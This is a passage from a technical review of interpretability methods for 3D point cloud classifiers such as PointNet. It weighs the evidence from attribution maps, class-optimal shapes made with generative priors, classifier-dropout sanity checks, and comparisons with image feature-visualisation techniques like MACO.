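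## What the shapes show about geometry and about single decisions

A class-optimal airplane generated by DAM, Tan's diffusion method, has a nose, wings and a tail, but we can't tell from the shape alone which of these parts raise the classifier's airplane score. Tan tried to find out by scoring every point of the generated shapes. The resulting maps are consistent with other evidence that PointNet's class scores depend heavily on tips and edges. The remaining geometric findings are each based on a few pictures, and none of them explains why a network classified a particular object as it did.

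### Scoring points along the denoising path

Integrated gradients usually adds up the gradient along a straight line from an uninformative baseline to the input. In *DAM*, Tan instead follows the path that the points take while the diffusion model turns noise into an object. The baseline is the initial noise $x_T$, and coordinate $i$ receives the attribution

$$A_i = (x_{0,i} - x_{T,i}) \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \frac{\partial F(x_t)}{\partial x_{t,i}},$$

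where $F$ is the classifier, $x_0$ is the finished shape and $T$ is 250. DAM computes these gradients anyway to guide the shape, so the map costs almost nothing extra.

On airplanes, the highest scores are at the tips of the nose, wings and tail, while points in the middle of the fuselage score lower. The pattern was the same for ModelNet40 and ShapeNet, although Tan trained a separate classifier and generator on each. On stools and round tables, the highest scores lie along the rim of the circular top.

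To test whether the highlighted points matter, Tan removed 5% of the points at a time, once starting with the highest-scoring points and once with the lowest-scoring. A good map should produce a large gap between the classifier's confidence curves for the two orders. The total gap over the removal of all the points was 91.1 for the denoising path, 4.2 for the usual straight line and 1.1 for random scores. Over the removal of the first half, the totals were 39.0, 1.4 and −0.1.

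The denoising path clearly performs better, but the size of the difference is hard to interpret because the paper gives no unit. If Tan summed over the 20 removal steps, the average gap is about 4.6 per step, which would be small in percentage points but large in logits. The printed formula also subtracts the curves in an order that would give a good map a negative result, presumably by mistake.

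Tan says that the critical points emerge early in denoising and that their attributions hardly change afterwards. However, the average rank correlation between the attribution maps of neighbouring steps is 0.753, compared with 0.986 for the straight line, so the ranking of the points keeps changing. He also reports much smaller numerical changes for the denoising path than for the straight line, but those measures shrink whenever all the scores are small.

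Tan's formula can give inaccurate attributions because it multiplies the average gradient by the total movement. An exact sum along the path would multiply each gradient by the movement in that step. Suppose a coordinate goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, with a gradient of 3 on the way out and 1 on the way back. The exact sum is 3 − 1 = 2, but Tan's attribution is 0 because the coordinate ended where it began.

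Noise is not necessarily a neutral baseline either. *InfoCons* reports that PointNet classifies 1,024 points stacked at the origin as a guitar with 99.2% certainty, so a classifier can still favour one class when the cloud has no visible shape.

### Tips and rims

Multiplying the average gradient by the total movement also favours tips. The initial noise is centred on the origin, so on average a point's total movement equals its final position. If every point had an average gradient of 2 towards the nose, a point at the tip (0.9) would get an average attribution of 1.8, and a point near the centre (0.1) would get 0.2.

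An older gradient method, the point cloud saliency map, has a similar bias because it multiplies each gradient by a power of the point's distance from the centre. *InfoCons* shows that this method's highest-scoring points cluster at the corners of objects even for classifiers with very different architectures, and attributes the clustering to the method.

Tips and edges probably do matter to PointNet, though, because its critical points also trace an object's rough skeleton. No gradient or distance factor could have distorted that result. The students who ran activation maximisation (AM) on PointNet++ also saw points move to an airplane's wingtips and nose.

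The high-scoring rim doesn't explain how the classifier separates similar classes such as stools and round tables, because both have it. The classifier must also use something else, perhaps the proportions. Mapping the difference between the "table" and "stool" logits would be a better way to find it than mapping each class separately.

### Two classes at once, and hidden layers

Tan also used DAM to make shapes for two classes at once. The generator's label and the classifiers' guidance are for one class on even steps and the other on odd steps. The results include a flat car body with a wing on each side, a table with a backrest, and a cone with the top of a bottle. Tan takes them as side evidence of which features represent each class.

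The winged car is weak evidence of the classifier's contribution, because alternating the generator's labels might produce the same mixture without any guidance. Keeping the label fixed at "car" while alternating the guidance would isolate that contribution. The paper also doesn't report whether PointNet gives the winged car a high score as both a car and an airplane, or whether removing the wings lowers its airplane score.

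Tan visualised hidden neurons in the first convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer of each alignment sub-network, and in the first fully connected layer after the final max-pooling. The sub-network layers gave rough outlines of airplanes, cars and chairs with many stray points. The layer after the final pooling gave more complete objects with fewer stray points.

Tan attributes the rough outlines to the earlier layers only having information about individual points. This is true of the two convolutional layers, but the fully connected layers in the sub-networks come after those networks' own max-pooling and receive information about the whole cloud, so their rough outlines need a different explanation. The generator needs a class label even when the target is a hidden neuron, which has no class. An outline of an airplane may therefore come from the label and reveal little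 about what the neuron detects.

Flow AM's most specific geometric finding, that its ShapeNet airplanes have blurred wings, concerns one class in one dataset. Tan attributes the blur to the many delta-winged airplanes the classifier learned from. This explanation is compatible with the similar attribution maps for the two datasets, since a delta wing also ends in two tips. The blur could instead come from averaging the target activations. To test this, one could keep the same classifier and average the activations of straight-winged airplanes only. If the wings stayed blurred, the averaging would not be the cause.

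### Parts of objects or regions of space

A high score at a wingtip may mean the network has learned something about wingtips, or only that it responds to any point in that region. Rios, van Stein and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Visualization for 3D Point Cloud Autoencoders*, argue for the second explanation. They trained three autoencoders on ShapeNet's cars, with latent codes of 2, 10 and 20 numbers, and coloured each point of a car by its activation in the last layer before max-pooling.

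Rios and colleagues moved a car forward by up to 0.20 and rotated it by up to 25 degrees in a test of the smallest autoencoder. The active region stayed in the same place, so it covered different parts of the car. In a second test, on the autoencoder with a ten-number code, they replaced a feature associated with a car's underbody with the same feature from a truck. The reconstructed car gained points in that region, but they did not resemble a truck's underbody. They conclude that the encoder represents which regions of space are occupied, not parts or styles of car.

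The outcome of the first test follows from the network's design. Every feature before pooling depends only on a point's own coordinates, so a point at (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) gets the same value whether it belongs to a bumper or a wheel. PointNet's per-point layers work the same way, except that its alignment sub-networks first adjust the coordinates using the whole cloud. If the alignment works well, an active region can follow a wingtip when the airplane turns.

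In a third test, Rios and colleagues fed the encoders a regular lattice of 64 × 64 × 64 points and predicted the highest activations in the regions that cars occupy most often. In the smallest autoencoder, the activations instead increased with distance from the average car, and in the larger ones, large portions of the lattice were active. The researchers now think that the features serve mainly to tell cars apart. This fits the high scores at tips and rims, because a point far out to the side distinguishes a wide object from a narrow one, whereas almost any object could have a point in the middle.

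The study included no classifier and no objects other than cars, so it can't show how PointNet separates airplanes from chairs. The two readings also overlap, because the layers after pooling can combine several regions, and "occupied far to the left and right, but not far above" crudely describes an airplane. To find out which reading fits PointNet, one could compute attributions for an airplane, shift it by 0.2 and compute them again. If PointNet has learned about wingtips, the high scores should move with them.

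### Plants classified as vases

PointNet classified several potted plants in ModelNet40 as vases. Tan compared these objects by eye with class-optimal shapes for "plant" and "vase". He concluded that the dataset was at fault, because the objects contain both a plant and a vase, so the single label "plant" is ambiguous.

He then checked this with 3D LIME, a local surrogate method he had developed with Kotthaus. It removes random sets of points from one object, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple model that predicts the output based on which points remain. Its weights are the points' attributions. Tan reports that the attributions led to roughly the same conclusion, but gives no numbers.

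Only the LIME result explains these errors. The classifier picks the class with the highest score for an object, and class-optimal shapes don't show how the scores for a single object compare. Suppose the vase score is 3 × neck + 2 × pot and the plant score is 4 × leaves, with every feature between 0 and 1. A potted plant with sparse leaves might have pot = 1, leaves = 0.4 and neck = 0. It scores 2.0 as a vase and 1.6 as a plant, so the classifier calls it a vase.

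The class-optimal vase in this example has a neck and a pot and scores 5, and the class-optimal plant has full foliage and scores 4. Nobody could tell from these shapes that "vase" won by 0.4 points, or that leaves of 0.6 would have reversed the decision. Someone comparing pictures might expect "plant", since the object has leaves and lacks the neck that counts most towards a vase. Deleting the pot would be a better test. In the example, the vase score would drop to 0 and "plant" would win, but Tan doesn't report trying this on the real objects.

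### Which points one prediction depends on

*InfoCons* addresses single predictions with a small additional network, trained while the classifier's weights stay fixed. For every point, the classifier has an intermediate list of features $z_i$. The additional network outputs a mask $m_i$ between 0 and 1 and mixes the features with noise:

$$\hat z_i = m_i z_i + (1-m_i)\,\epsilon_i .$$

The noise $\epsilon_i$ has the mean and variance of real features, so the next layer still receives fairly normal input from a masked point. Training rewards masks that keep the class predictable and penalises them for the information they let through. Points with high mask values are supposed to be the ones the prediction depends on.

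The method traces one of DGCNN's errors on ModelNet40, involving "plant", to a missing pot, and another, involving "flower pot", to the network's attention to the pot. These examples resemble Tan's, but here the explanation comes from the misclassified object itself.

The main numerical test removes the 500 points that a method ranks as most critical, out of an object's 1,024, and measures DGCNN's accuracy on the rest. Lower accuracy means the method found points that mattered more. Critical Points++, one of the baselines, scores points by average pooling instead of max-pooling.

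| Method in the test by *InfoCons* | Accuracy after removal | Time per object |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency map, 20 rounds | 79.9% | 0.85 s |
| Critical Points++ | 75.1% | 0.01 s |
| *InfoCons*, one pass | 73.5% | 0.01 s |
| *InfoCons*, 20 rounds | 63.7% | 0.29 s |
| 3D LIME, 1,000 queries | 45.2% | 4.54 s |

3D LIME does best by a wide margin, though it is also the slowest. *InfoCons* objects that 3D LIME's critical points are hard to interpret and that the test is imperfect. Removing points from certain places can leave a cloud unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may lower accuracy. The concern about the test is fair, but it applies equally to *InfoCons*'s own results and to Tan's removal test for DAM.

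*InfoCons* trains a network to produce masks that work well on average over the training data. The masks are meant to keep the prediction and mark a coherent part, but both aims are terms in a loss that training may satisfy only partly, so neither is guaranteed for a particular object.

### Explaining by examples

*XSPLAIN* guarantees that adding its explanations leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged. It multiplies the features $z$ by a rotation matrix $U$, chosen so that each new feature dominates the region where it is most active. It then compensates for the rotation in the weights $W$ of the final layer:

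$$(W U^{\top})(U z) = W z .$$

The class scores are therefore the same with and without the rotation. Training the classifier and the interpretable features together would have been simpler, but it reduced accuracy from 88.0% to between 62.5% and 72.6% in the paper's tests on ShapeSplat.

The guarantee of an unchanged prediction covers only the rotation. Because *XSPLAIN* pools features by voxel, it explains its own modified network and can't be attached to an ordinary PointNet. An unchanged prediction also doesn't prove that the highlighted regions caused it. Deleting the five most active voxels reduced accuracy by 6.8% on the Toys dataset and 6.1% on MACGS. The regions evidently contribute to the predictions, but most correct predictions stayed correct without them.

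The researchers also asked 51 people to compare *XSPLAIN* with the attribution methods LIME and PointSHAP. Each participant saw three objects and picked the best explanation for each.

| Object | LIME | PointSHAP | *XSPLAIN* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 16 | 26 |
| Second | 8 | 18 | 25 |
| Third | 11 | 17 | 23 |
| Total | 28 (18.3%) | 51 (33.3%) | 74 (48.4%) |

People chose *XSPLAIN* most often for all three objects, but for the third object the choices did not differ significantly from an even split. For the first two, its lead over PointSHAP wasn't significant either. That lead is significant only when all 153 choices are pooled, and the pooled test treats each person's three answers as independent, which the paper acknowledges is not strictly correct.

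Participants also rated how confident each explanation made them that the classification was correct. The ratings differed significantly for only one of the three objects. High confidence isn't necessarily a good result, since an explanation that makes a wrong classification look convincing would also score well. Asking people to predict how the classifier would respond to a modified object would have measured their understanding more directly.

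*XSPLAIN* was always "Method C" and was the only method to show matching examples from the training data. The study can't separate the effect of these examples from a preference for the highlighted regions.

### Regions sufficient for a prediction

*MiSS* makes the strongest claim about an individual object, because it searches for a minimal set of segments sufficient for the prediction. It forms the segments, 16 for ModelNet40, by clustering the points by position and curvature. A set $C$ is sufficient if the prediction $y$ survives often enough when realistic patches replace all the other segments:

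$$\Pr\big[f(\tilde P_C) = y\big] \ge \tau ,$$

where $\tilde P_C$ is the patched object, $f$ is the classifier and $\tau$ is a threshold that the user chooses. The set is minimal if no smaller set within it is also sufficient.

*MiSS* estimates the probability by testing patched objects until a confidence interval lies entirely above or below the threshold. If that doesn't happen within the permitted number of tests, it uses the observed share instead, which weakens the statistical guarantee. A logic solver selects the next set to test. If the search finishes, no sufficient set has fewer segments than the one it returns, but if time runs out, the returned set is guaranteed only to be sufficient.

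The minimality guarantee also requires that adding a segment never makes a sufficient set insufficient, which may not hold. For example, the classifier may predict "vase" from a pot alone but "plant" from a pot with leaves. When *MiSS* rejects a set, it discards every subset without testing it, so it could miss a valid explanation. It would still find the pot, because it tests single segments first, but it could miss larger sufficient sets this way.

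With *MiSS*, PointNet kept its prediction on 90.2% of patched ModelNet40 objects, compared with 84.8% for the best of four rule-based methods. For PointMLP, the figures were 87.0% and 65.8%. *MiSS* did better partly because it searches for exactly the property that the test measures. On ShapeNet, all the methods scored at least 93%, which left little room for improvement. The search took 20 to 39 seconds per object on average, and stopping at the first sufficient set reduced this to 4 to 23 seconds with almost no loss.

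The guarantee depends on the segments and patches as well as on the classifier. If one segment contains both the pot and the lowest leaves, *MiSS* can't determine which of them mattered. With suitable segments, it could test Tan's reading of the potted plants. If that reading is right, the classifier should still predict "vase" when patches replace the leaves, but not when patches replace the pot.

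## Whether the shape comes from the classifier or from the prior

If a class-optimal table has four legs, PointNet may score legs highly, or the generator may produce them because nearly every table in its training data has them. Tan tried to separate these explanations for AE, his plain autoencoder, by damaging the classifier and generating the shapes again. His experiments with DAM, the diffusion method, also include a comparison relevant to where a shape's class comes from. Both results suggest that the generator supplies most of what makes the shapes recognisable, but neither experiment measures how much the classifier adds.

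### Damaging the classifier

A faithful explanation of a network should change if someone deletes so many of the network's weights that it can no longer tell a table from a bed. If the explanation stays the same, its content must come from somewhere other than the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced this kind of check for attribution maps, and Tan cites its finding that some of these maps do not depend on the model.

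*Flow AM* applies the check to class-optimal shapes. Tan took a PointNet trained on ModelNet40 and dropped each parameter with a fixed probability. He writes that the network almost loses its ability to classify at 50%. He then ran AE and Flow AM on the damaged networks for every class and measured the one-way Chamfer distance (CD) to real objects. He left out the Fréchet distance because Flow AM's objective already reduces it.

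| Parameters dropped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD of AE's shapes | 0.044 | 0.050 | 0.059 | 0.055 | 0.056 | 0.057 |
| CD of Flow AM's shapes | 0.081 | 0.144 | 0.246 | 0.147 | 0.164 | 0.185 |

AE's CD rises by about a third over the first two steps and then stays level. Even its worst value is better than Flow AM's on the intact network. In the pictures for "table", AE's outline is still clear when 40% of the parameters are missing, and the tabletop is still visible at 50%. Flow AM's table loses its shape as soon as a few parameters are missing.

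Tan concludes that AE fails the check because its contours come mainly from the generator, and that Flow AM's information comes from the classifier. He repeats the test in his dissertation but describes it more cautiously, saying that the damaged classifiers suffer "a certain degree of accuracy loss" and that AE is in danger of being unfaithful. Neither version gives the accuracy of the damaged networks.

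### Outline and class in AE's shapes

The test is strong evidence that AE's clean outlines come from its decoder. But the decoder receives no class label, so it can't explain why a search for "table" still returns a table. The damaged network may still steer the search there. Accuracy depends on how the logits of all the classes compare, whereas AE follows the gradient of only one. If the damage added 10 to the "vase" logit for every input and changed nothing else, the network would classify almost everything as a vase, and its accuracy would collapse. AE would still produce the same table, because adding a constant doesn't change any gradient. Random dropout does far more harm than this, but a network that can barely classify may still have a usable gradient for "table".

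The object's class could also come from the starting code. AE starts from an encoded average of real objects, and it is unclear from Tan's description whether he used one average for the whole dataset or one for each class. With one per class, a search that barely moved from its starting point could return the right kind of object even if the gradient were useless.

We cannot tell from the CD values whether AE's shapes kept their class. In one of Tan's experiments with DAM, a generator without labels produced shapes that PointNet hardly ever assigned to the intended class, yet their CD was only 0.069. AE's CD at 50% dropout was 0.057, about halfway between its original 0.044 and 0.069. The comparison is rough because the generators differ, but some of AE's shapes could have turned into objects of other classes without raising the average CD much. Tan shows shapes from damaged networks only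 for "table" and "bed". Checking whether the searches for "table" and "airplane" still gave different results would have been more informative.

### Flow AM's collapse

Flow AM's output changes when PointNet is damaged, as a faithful method's should, but a fragile method's output would change too. Even a damaged PointNet has some shape that maximises its "table" score, and a faithful method should find that shape whether or not it looks like a table. CD only measures the distance to real objects, so it can't distinguish that shape from the result of a failed search.

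The damaged network's "table" logit for Flow AM's deformed table would help to show whether we can learn something about that network from the table (if the logit is high) or the search has failed (if it is low), but *Flow AM* doesn't report these logits. CD alone is unsuitable here because it could make plain AM, which uses no prior, seem not to depend on the classifier at all. Plain AM's scattered points have a poor CD on the intact PointNet and would probably have a poor CD on a damaged one too, so the CD might change little.

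There is also evidence that *Flow AM*'s method breaks easily when the classifier is intact. To make the shapes more varied, Tan added Gaussian noise to the starting cloud, the target activations or every step of the search. A little noise did not make them varied, and a lot of noise in the starting cloud or during the search destroyed the outline completely.

The results also depend on $\beta$, the weight that balances the continuity of the points against the matching of activations. At values well below 0.1, most points stay too close together for anyone to recognise the object. At higher values, almost all gather around the critical points and leave a hole in the middle. Tan warns that the settings for one classifier may not suit another and that each new classifier needs extensive tuning. If he kept the intact PointNet's settings for the dropout test, unsuitable settings could explain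 part of the collapse.

The paper also doesn't state whether Tan recomputed the target activations, which are averages over real objects, after damaging the network. The algorithm in his dissertation takes them from the classifier being explained, which suggests that he did, but the account of the dropout test doesn't confirm it. If he kept the old targets, the damaged network may have been unable to match them. For example, if the target for two neurons is (3, 4) and the damage leaves the second neuron stuck at zero, the cosine similarity can't exceed 0.6 for any arrangement of the points. The shape might then collapse only because the targets came from the undamaged network.

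Flow AM's CD also doesn't rise steadily as more parameters are removed. It peaks at 0.246 at 20% and falls to 0.147 at 30%. The parameters are chosen at random, so one draw can remove more important weights than another, and the paper doesn't state how many draws it used. Repeating each dropout rate with several random draws would show whether the peak is due to chance.

A collapse can even count against an explanation, by a standard Tan proposes elsewhere in his dissertation. He pruned parameters that mattered little from image classifiers and argued that the explanations should stay nearly the same as long as the predictions did. He also tracked the pruned networks' accuracy and how often they agreed with the original. Random dropout removes important parameters too, so the standard doesn't transfer directly, but it shows why the missing accuracies matter. Dropping 10% of the parameters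 already raises Flow AM's CD from 0.081 to 0.144. Such a large change would be a reason to doubt Flow AM if PointNet still classified most objects correctly at that point, but would support Tan's interpretation if it no longer could.

### Where DAM's shapes get their class

Tan didn't run the dropout test on DAM, although he had released DAM three months before *Flow AM*. But one of DAM's ablations comes close to testing the same question. Tan ran the method with PointwiseNet, Luo and Hu's generator, once without class labels and once with them. The classifier's gradient guided the denoising both times. The table shows how often PointNet assigned the finished shape to the intended class, and includes the two cases that would complete the comparison.

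| PointwiseNet as DAM's generator | With classifier guidance | Without classifier guidance |
|---|---|---|
| With class labels | 70.2% | not reported |
| Without class labels | 3.8% | 2.5%, expected by chance |

The 2.5% chance rate doesn't depend on which classes the generator prefers. If it produced only chairs, the ten shapes intended as chairs would succeed and the other 390 would fail, which is still a 2.5% success rate. A success rate of 3.8% is about 15 of the 400 shapes. Chance alone would produce 15 or more successes about 8% of the time, so there is little sign that guidance alone steered the shapes towards their classes.

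Adding the label raised the success rate to 70.2%. So with this generator, the label almost entirely determines whether the result is a chair or an airplane. The classifier might still influence what kind of chair it is, but the success rate doesn't measure that.

Tan suggests that an unsuitable generator can obstruct the guidance, which has only a limited number of steps. This may be correct, but it doesn't make the shapes more faithful, because they can't reflect what the classifier has learned if the generator blocks the classifier's gradient.

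Guidance has some effect when the generator has a label. With the PDT, Tan's own generator, switching the target from log-softmax to the logit made nearly all the shapes succeed. The logit would also be worth trying with the unlabelled PointwiseNet, in case log-softmax was a poor target for choosing between classes.

Two other variants of the PDT differ from the complete method only in the inputs to an attention block, and both still receive the class label. Their CDs are 0.042 and 0.036, slightly better than the complete method's 0.045, and Tan describes their airplanes as complete and recognisable. Yet PointNet assigned only 8.75% and 6.25% of their shapes to the intended class. An airplane from either variant, presented as an explanation of PointNet, would probably be a shape that PointNet doesn't classify as an airplane.

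The *DAM* paper reports no run without classifier guidance, so it doesn't show how much the guidance contributed to the success rate of about 70%. If the labelled PointwiseNet also reached about 70% without guidance, the classifier would have contributed nothing, whereas if it reached only 30%, guidance would account for the other 40 percentage points.

### The case for priors

These results don't show that omitting the prior would be better. Plain AM produces scattered points that nobody can interpret, so they explain very little, however faithful they are to the classifier. PointNet was also trained only on realistic objects, so its response to a point far outside the normal range is extrapolation. A user who wants to know how it classifies furniture has good reason to search only among shapes that resemble furniture.

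Tan expresses the aim of a generative prior as drawing a shape from a product of two probabilities:

$$x^* \sim p_G(x)\, p_F(y \mid x),$$

where $p_G(x)$ is how probable the shape is under the generator and $p_F(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $y$. Suppose the damage is so severe that the classifier gives every shape the same probability of 1/40. The second factor is then a constant, and $x^*$ is simply a random object from the generator. It still looks realistic, but its class no longer depends on $y$.

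This formula predicts AE's realistic outlines on a damaged network, because a generative prior is supposed to produce realistic outlines for any classifier. The method would fail if it kept producing tables for "table" after the classifier had lost all information about tables. Whether AE failed in this way therefore depends on whether its shapes kept their class and whether the damaged PointNet still had a usable gradient.

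Giving the generator a class label changes the first factor to $p_G(x \mid y)$. The method then generates a table for the label "table" even if the classifier's output is constant. An unlabelled generator is therefore the better prior for explaining the classifier, because the class information has to come from the classifier. This can be difficult in practice, as DAM's success rate of 3.8% shows.

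Even an unlabelled generator can add parts that the classifier ignores, and a viewer may assume that PointNet needs them. Tan made a similar point about distance measures in his first paper on the subject, where he noted that a generator that reproduced a real object perfectly would have a distance of zero but would not help anyone understand the classifier. In *Flow AM*, he later recommended using generative models with caution because of the risk to fidelity, although the target activations in that method are also a prior.

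### Controls that would separate the sources

The simplest control would be to run DAM without guidance. If the guided and unguided runs start from the same noise and use the same random numbers at every step, any difference between the finished shapes must come from the classifier's gradient. For AE, the equivalent is to compare the decoded starting code with the final shape. Both comparisons should include the class logit of each shape, since a visible change in the shape may not raise it.

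The highest-scoring real objects would be another useful comparison. Tan shows five for "table" in his paper on the autoencoders and five for "vase" in the *DAM* paper, but doesn't give their logits. If a real table scores higher than the optimised one, the search hasn't found the highest-scoring realistic table.

Another control is to train a new PointNet on randomly assigned labels, as Adebayo and colleagues did with image classifiers to test attribution maps. The network can memorise its training objects, but its "table" neuron has no particular connection with tables. If AE still produced a table for that neuron, the table would have to come from the decoder or the starting code. Unlike dropout, this control uses normally trained weights, so missing parameters couldn't explain a poor result.

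Swapping two labels would be easier to interpret. If all the tables in the training set are labelled "airplane" and all the airplanes "table", a faithful method should produce an airplane for "table". DAM can be tested without a new classifier, by giving the generator the label "table" while guiding it with PointNet's "airplane" neuron. If the result is an ordinary table, the label has overridden the classifier.

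These controls show whether the classifier affects the shape, but not whether the shape contains the features the classifier uses. Testing this requires a classifier with a known shortcut. For example, one could add a small cluster of points next to every chair in the training set and to no other object. If adding the cluster to a real table then makes the classifier predict "chair", it has learned the shortcut, and a faithful class-optimal chair should include the cluster.

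A generator trained only on ordinary objects may be unable to produce the cluster, while one trained on the altered dataset would learn to put it beside every chair, even without guidance. One solution is to add the cluster to half of the generator's training objects, regardless of class. About half of the chairs generated without guidance should then have it. If guidance from the shortcut classifier raised this to 95%, while guidance from a normal classifier left it at 50%, the increase would have to come from the shortcut. A rise to only 55% would mean that the method detects the classifier's main feature only weakly.

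None of the papers that introduced AE, DAM and Flow AM reports a run with random labels, swapped labels or a planted shortcut.

### Replication

Tan is the sole author of those three papers and of the 2025 follow-up to *Flow AM*. He also designed the composite score he uses to rank AE and DAM. The dropout test is more credible because it counts against one of his earlier methods, but it also favours the method that the same paper introduces. The test covers only one of his generative methods, AE, and leaves out AED, NAED and DAM.

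Nobody else seems to have published a rerun of the three methods or the dropout test. *Explainability of Point Cloud Neural Networks Using SMILE* (2024) reviews the autoencoder methods and DAM, and repeats the claim that DAM performs better. *XAI for Point Cloud Data using Perturbations based on Meaningful Segmentation* cites both the autoencoder paper and *Flow AM*. The closest thing to an independent check is the student project at Carnegie Mellon University, which used no generator and got only crude arrangements of points from PointNet++. That agrees with Tan's finding that plain AM fails, but it isn't evidence about AE, DAM or Flow AM.

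Tan has released code for all three methods, so other researchers could repeat the dropout test with several random draws at each rate and record the accuracies and logits. They could also run DAM without guidance and check its conflicting success rates.

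## How the three-dimensional methods compare with feature visualisation for images

Image researchers found years before Tan that inputs optimised for a class can be unrecognisable, and they have since run controls and human experiments that his point cloud studies lack. But most of their techniques for making these inputs recognisable depend on the pixel grid, so they do not transfer directly to points or meshes.

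### High-frequency noise and runaway points

Without a prior, gradient ascent on an image covers it with fine-grained noise. *Feature Visualization* attributes this partly to pooling and to strided convolutions, whose filters move across the image several pixels at a time. Suppose a filter is three pixels wide and moves two pixels per step, so it covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. It covers pixels 3 and 5 twice, but pixels 2, 4 and 6 only once. If all the weights are 1 and every output counts equally towards the score, the gradient across pixels 2 to 6 is 1, 2, 1, 2, 1. Each step of gradient ascent then adds stripes one pixel wide, whatever the image shows.

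A voxel network with strided filters should suffer from the same kind of noise as an image network, but in three dimensions. Plain gradient ascent fails on PointNet, whose per-point layers have no strides, because a few points move far away while most have no gradient. Image techniques mostly suppress unwanted detail, but techniques for point clouds must also arrange the points that don't affect the score.

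### Optimising waves instead of pixels

Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradations to patterns that alternate at every pixel. *Feature Visualization* optimises the waves $z$ instead of the pixels:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z),$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves up, and $w$ gives broad waves more effect per step than fine ones.

A two-pixel image can be written as $x_1 = 4m + d$ and $x_2 = 4m - d$, where $m$ is the broad part and $d$ the fine part. If the score's derivatives for the two pixels are 3 and 1, a gradient step of size $\epsilon$ on the pixels changes them by $3\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The derivatives for $m$ and $d$ are 4 × (3 + 1) = 16 and 3 − 1 = 2, so a step of the same size in $m$ and $d$ changes the pixels by $66\epsilon$ and $62\epsilon$, which are nearly equal. Every image is still reachable, so the highest possible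 score stays the same, but the search may end at a different local maximum. Olah's group could not settle whether changing variables only speeds up the search or also acts as a prior.

The waves suit photographs because neighbouring pixels are related in much the same way everywhere in the frame. 3D waves can represent a voxel grid, but they suit it less well because the objects in ModelNet40 are centred and the corners of the grid are mostly empty. On a mesh, the eigenvectors of the Laplacian can serve as waves because they are patterns of movement, some varying slowly across the surface and others rapidly.

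Points have no fixed neighbours, but one could optimise a smooth displacement field that moves all of them. In the earlier four-point example, only B, at $x = 0.9$, had a derivative in the $x$ direction, and it was 2. Suppose each point moves by $a + bx$ and the search adjusts $a$ and $b$. After one step of size 0.1, $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.18, so B moves by 0.36. Point A, which plain activation maximisation (AM) never moved, moves by 0.24. Like a decoder, the field makes points move together, but it needs no training data. However, a smooth field can only deform the starting cloud, so it would have difficulty pulling four separate legs out of a ball. *Flow AM* mentions the Fourier method as an image technique but doesn't test it on point clouds.

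### Random shifts and missing points

A second technique looks for an image that keeps its high score when it moves slightly:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[a(\tau(x))\big],$$

where $\tau$ is a random transformation. At each of 2,560 steps, *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. A shift of one pixel turns the striped gradient 1, 2, 1, 2 into 2, 1, 2, 1. The average is 1.5 for every pixel, so the stripes cancel.

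Shifting a voxel grid by whole cells should have the same effect, and random cameras have a similar effect for meshes. Shifting a point cloud doesn't help the points without a gradient, because the point with the largest $x$ keeps the largest $x$. Rotation can change which point lies furthest in a given direction, but deleting random points would probably give more of the points a gradient. In the four-point example, the $x$ coordinates are 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If each step deletes each point with probability 1/2, these points supply the maximum in 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 of the steps, so all four receive a gradient some of the time.

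In a larger cloud, the point with the tenth-highest value for a feature would supply the maximum about once in 1,024 steps, or about 20 times in a search of 20,000 steps. PointNet's 1,024 pooled features rank the points differently, so many more points would move than in plain AM. Deletion would also lower the average score of shapes that depend on one or two points. However, deletion might still not produce a chair, because a feature whose value increases outwards would then pull several points away from the object instead of one.

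### MACO

The Fourier method works poorly on large recent image networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that its pictures for a vision transformer contained far more high-frequency detail than photographs do. Their method, MACO, separates each wave into a magnitude $r$, which is its strength, and a phase $\varphi$, which determines where its crests lie. It sets the magnitudes to their average over natural images and optimises only the phases:

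$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi}\big), \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{photos}}\,\lvert \mathcal{F}(x)\rvert .$$

Edges appear where the crests of many waves line up, and people recognise objects more by phase than by magnitude. Fixing the magnitudes also fixes the length of $x$, because the squared length of an image is proportional to the sum of its squared magnitudes. Erhan and colleagues also fixed the length in 2009. The only random transformations MACO needs are crops that average a quarter of the image and a little added noise.

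Fel and colleagues gave pictures optimised on FlexiViT, a vision transformer, to six other classifiers, which recognised the intended class in 64% to 96% of cases, compared with 25% to 61% for the Fourier method. However, making the pictures more recognisable lowered their logits on FlexiViT. Removing the crops raised the average logit from 5.1 to 8.2, and removing the noise as well raised it to 11.7, but the pictures moved further from real photographs. In PointNet, by contrast, Flow AM's recognisable shapes scored as high as plain AM's scattered points.

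*SpiderNets* (2025) reports a similar test for networks that predict how much fear a picture arouses. An ImageNet classifier that had not been trained on fear was given 500 pictures optimised for one of these networks. It classified 83.8% of them as "tarantula" and none as any other spider. The classifier and the fear network were both ResNets, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six different designs. A similar test for point clouds could use DGCNN to classify shapes optimised for PointNet.

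MACO also uses a prior, although Fel and colleagues stress that it needs no generative model. Its average magnitudes come from real photographs, but they are the same for every class, so they contain no information about what a shark looks like. Flow AM's target activations are specific to each class, which makes them a much stronger prior. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that even MACO's prior can conceal a spurious feature, because showing it may require an image with an unnatural spectrum.

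On a voxel grid, one could fix the average 3D magnitudes in the same way, but the result would generally contain cells that are neither full nor empty. On a mesh, each Laplacian wave has a coefficient with three components, so one could fix its length and optimise its direction. This would require reference meshes with the same connections between vertices. A point cloud $\{p_i\}$ also has a spectrum,

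$$f(k) = \sum_i e^{-2\pi i\, k\cdot p_i}$$

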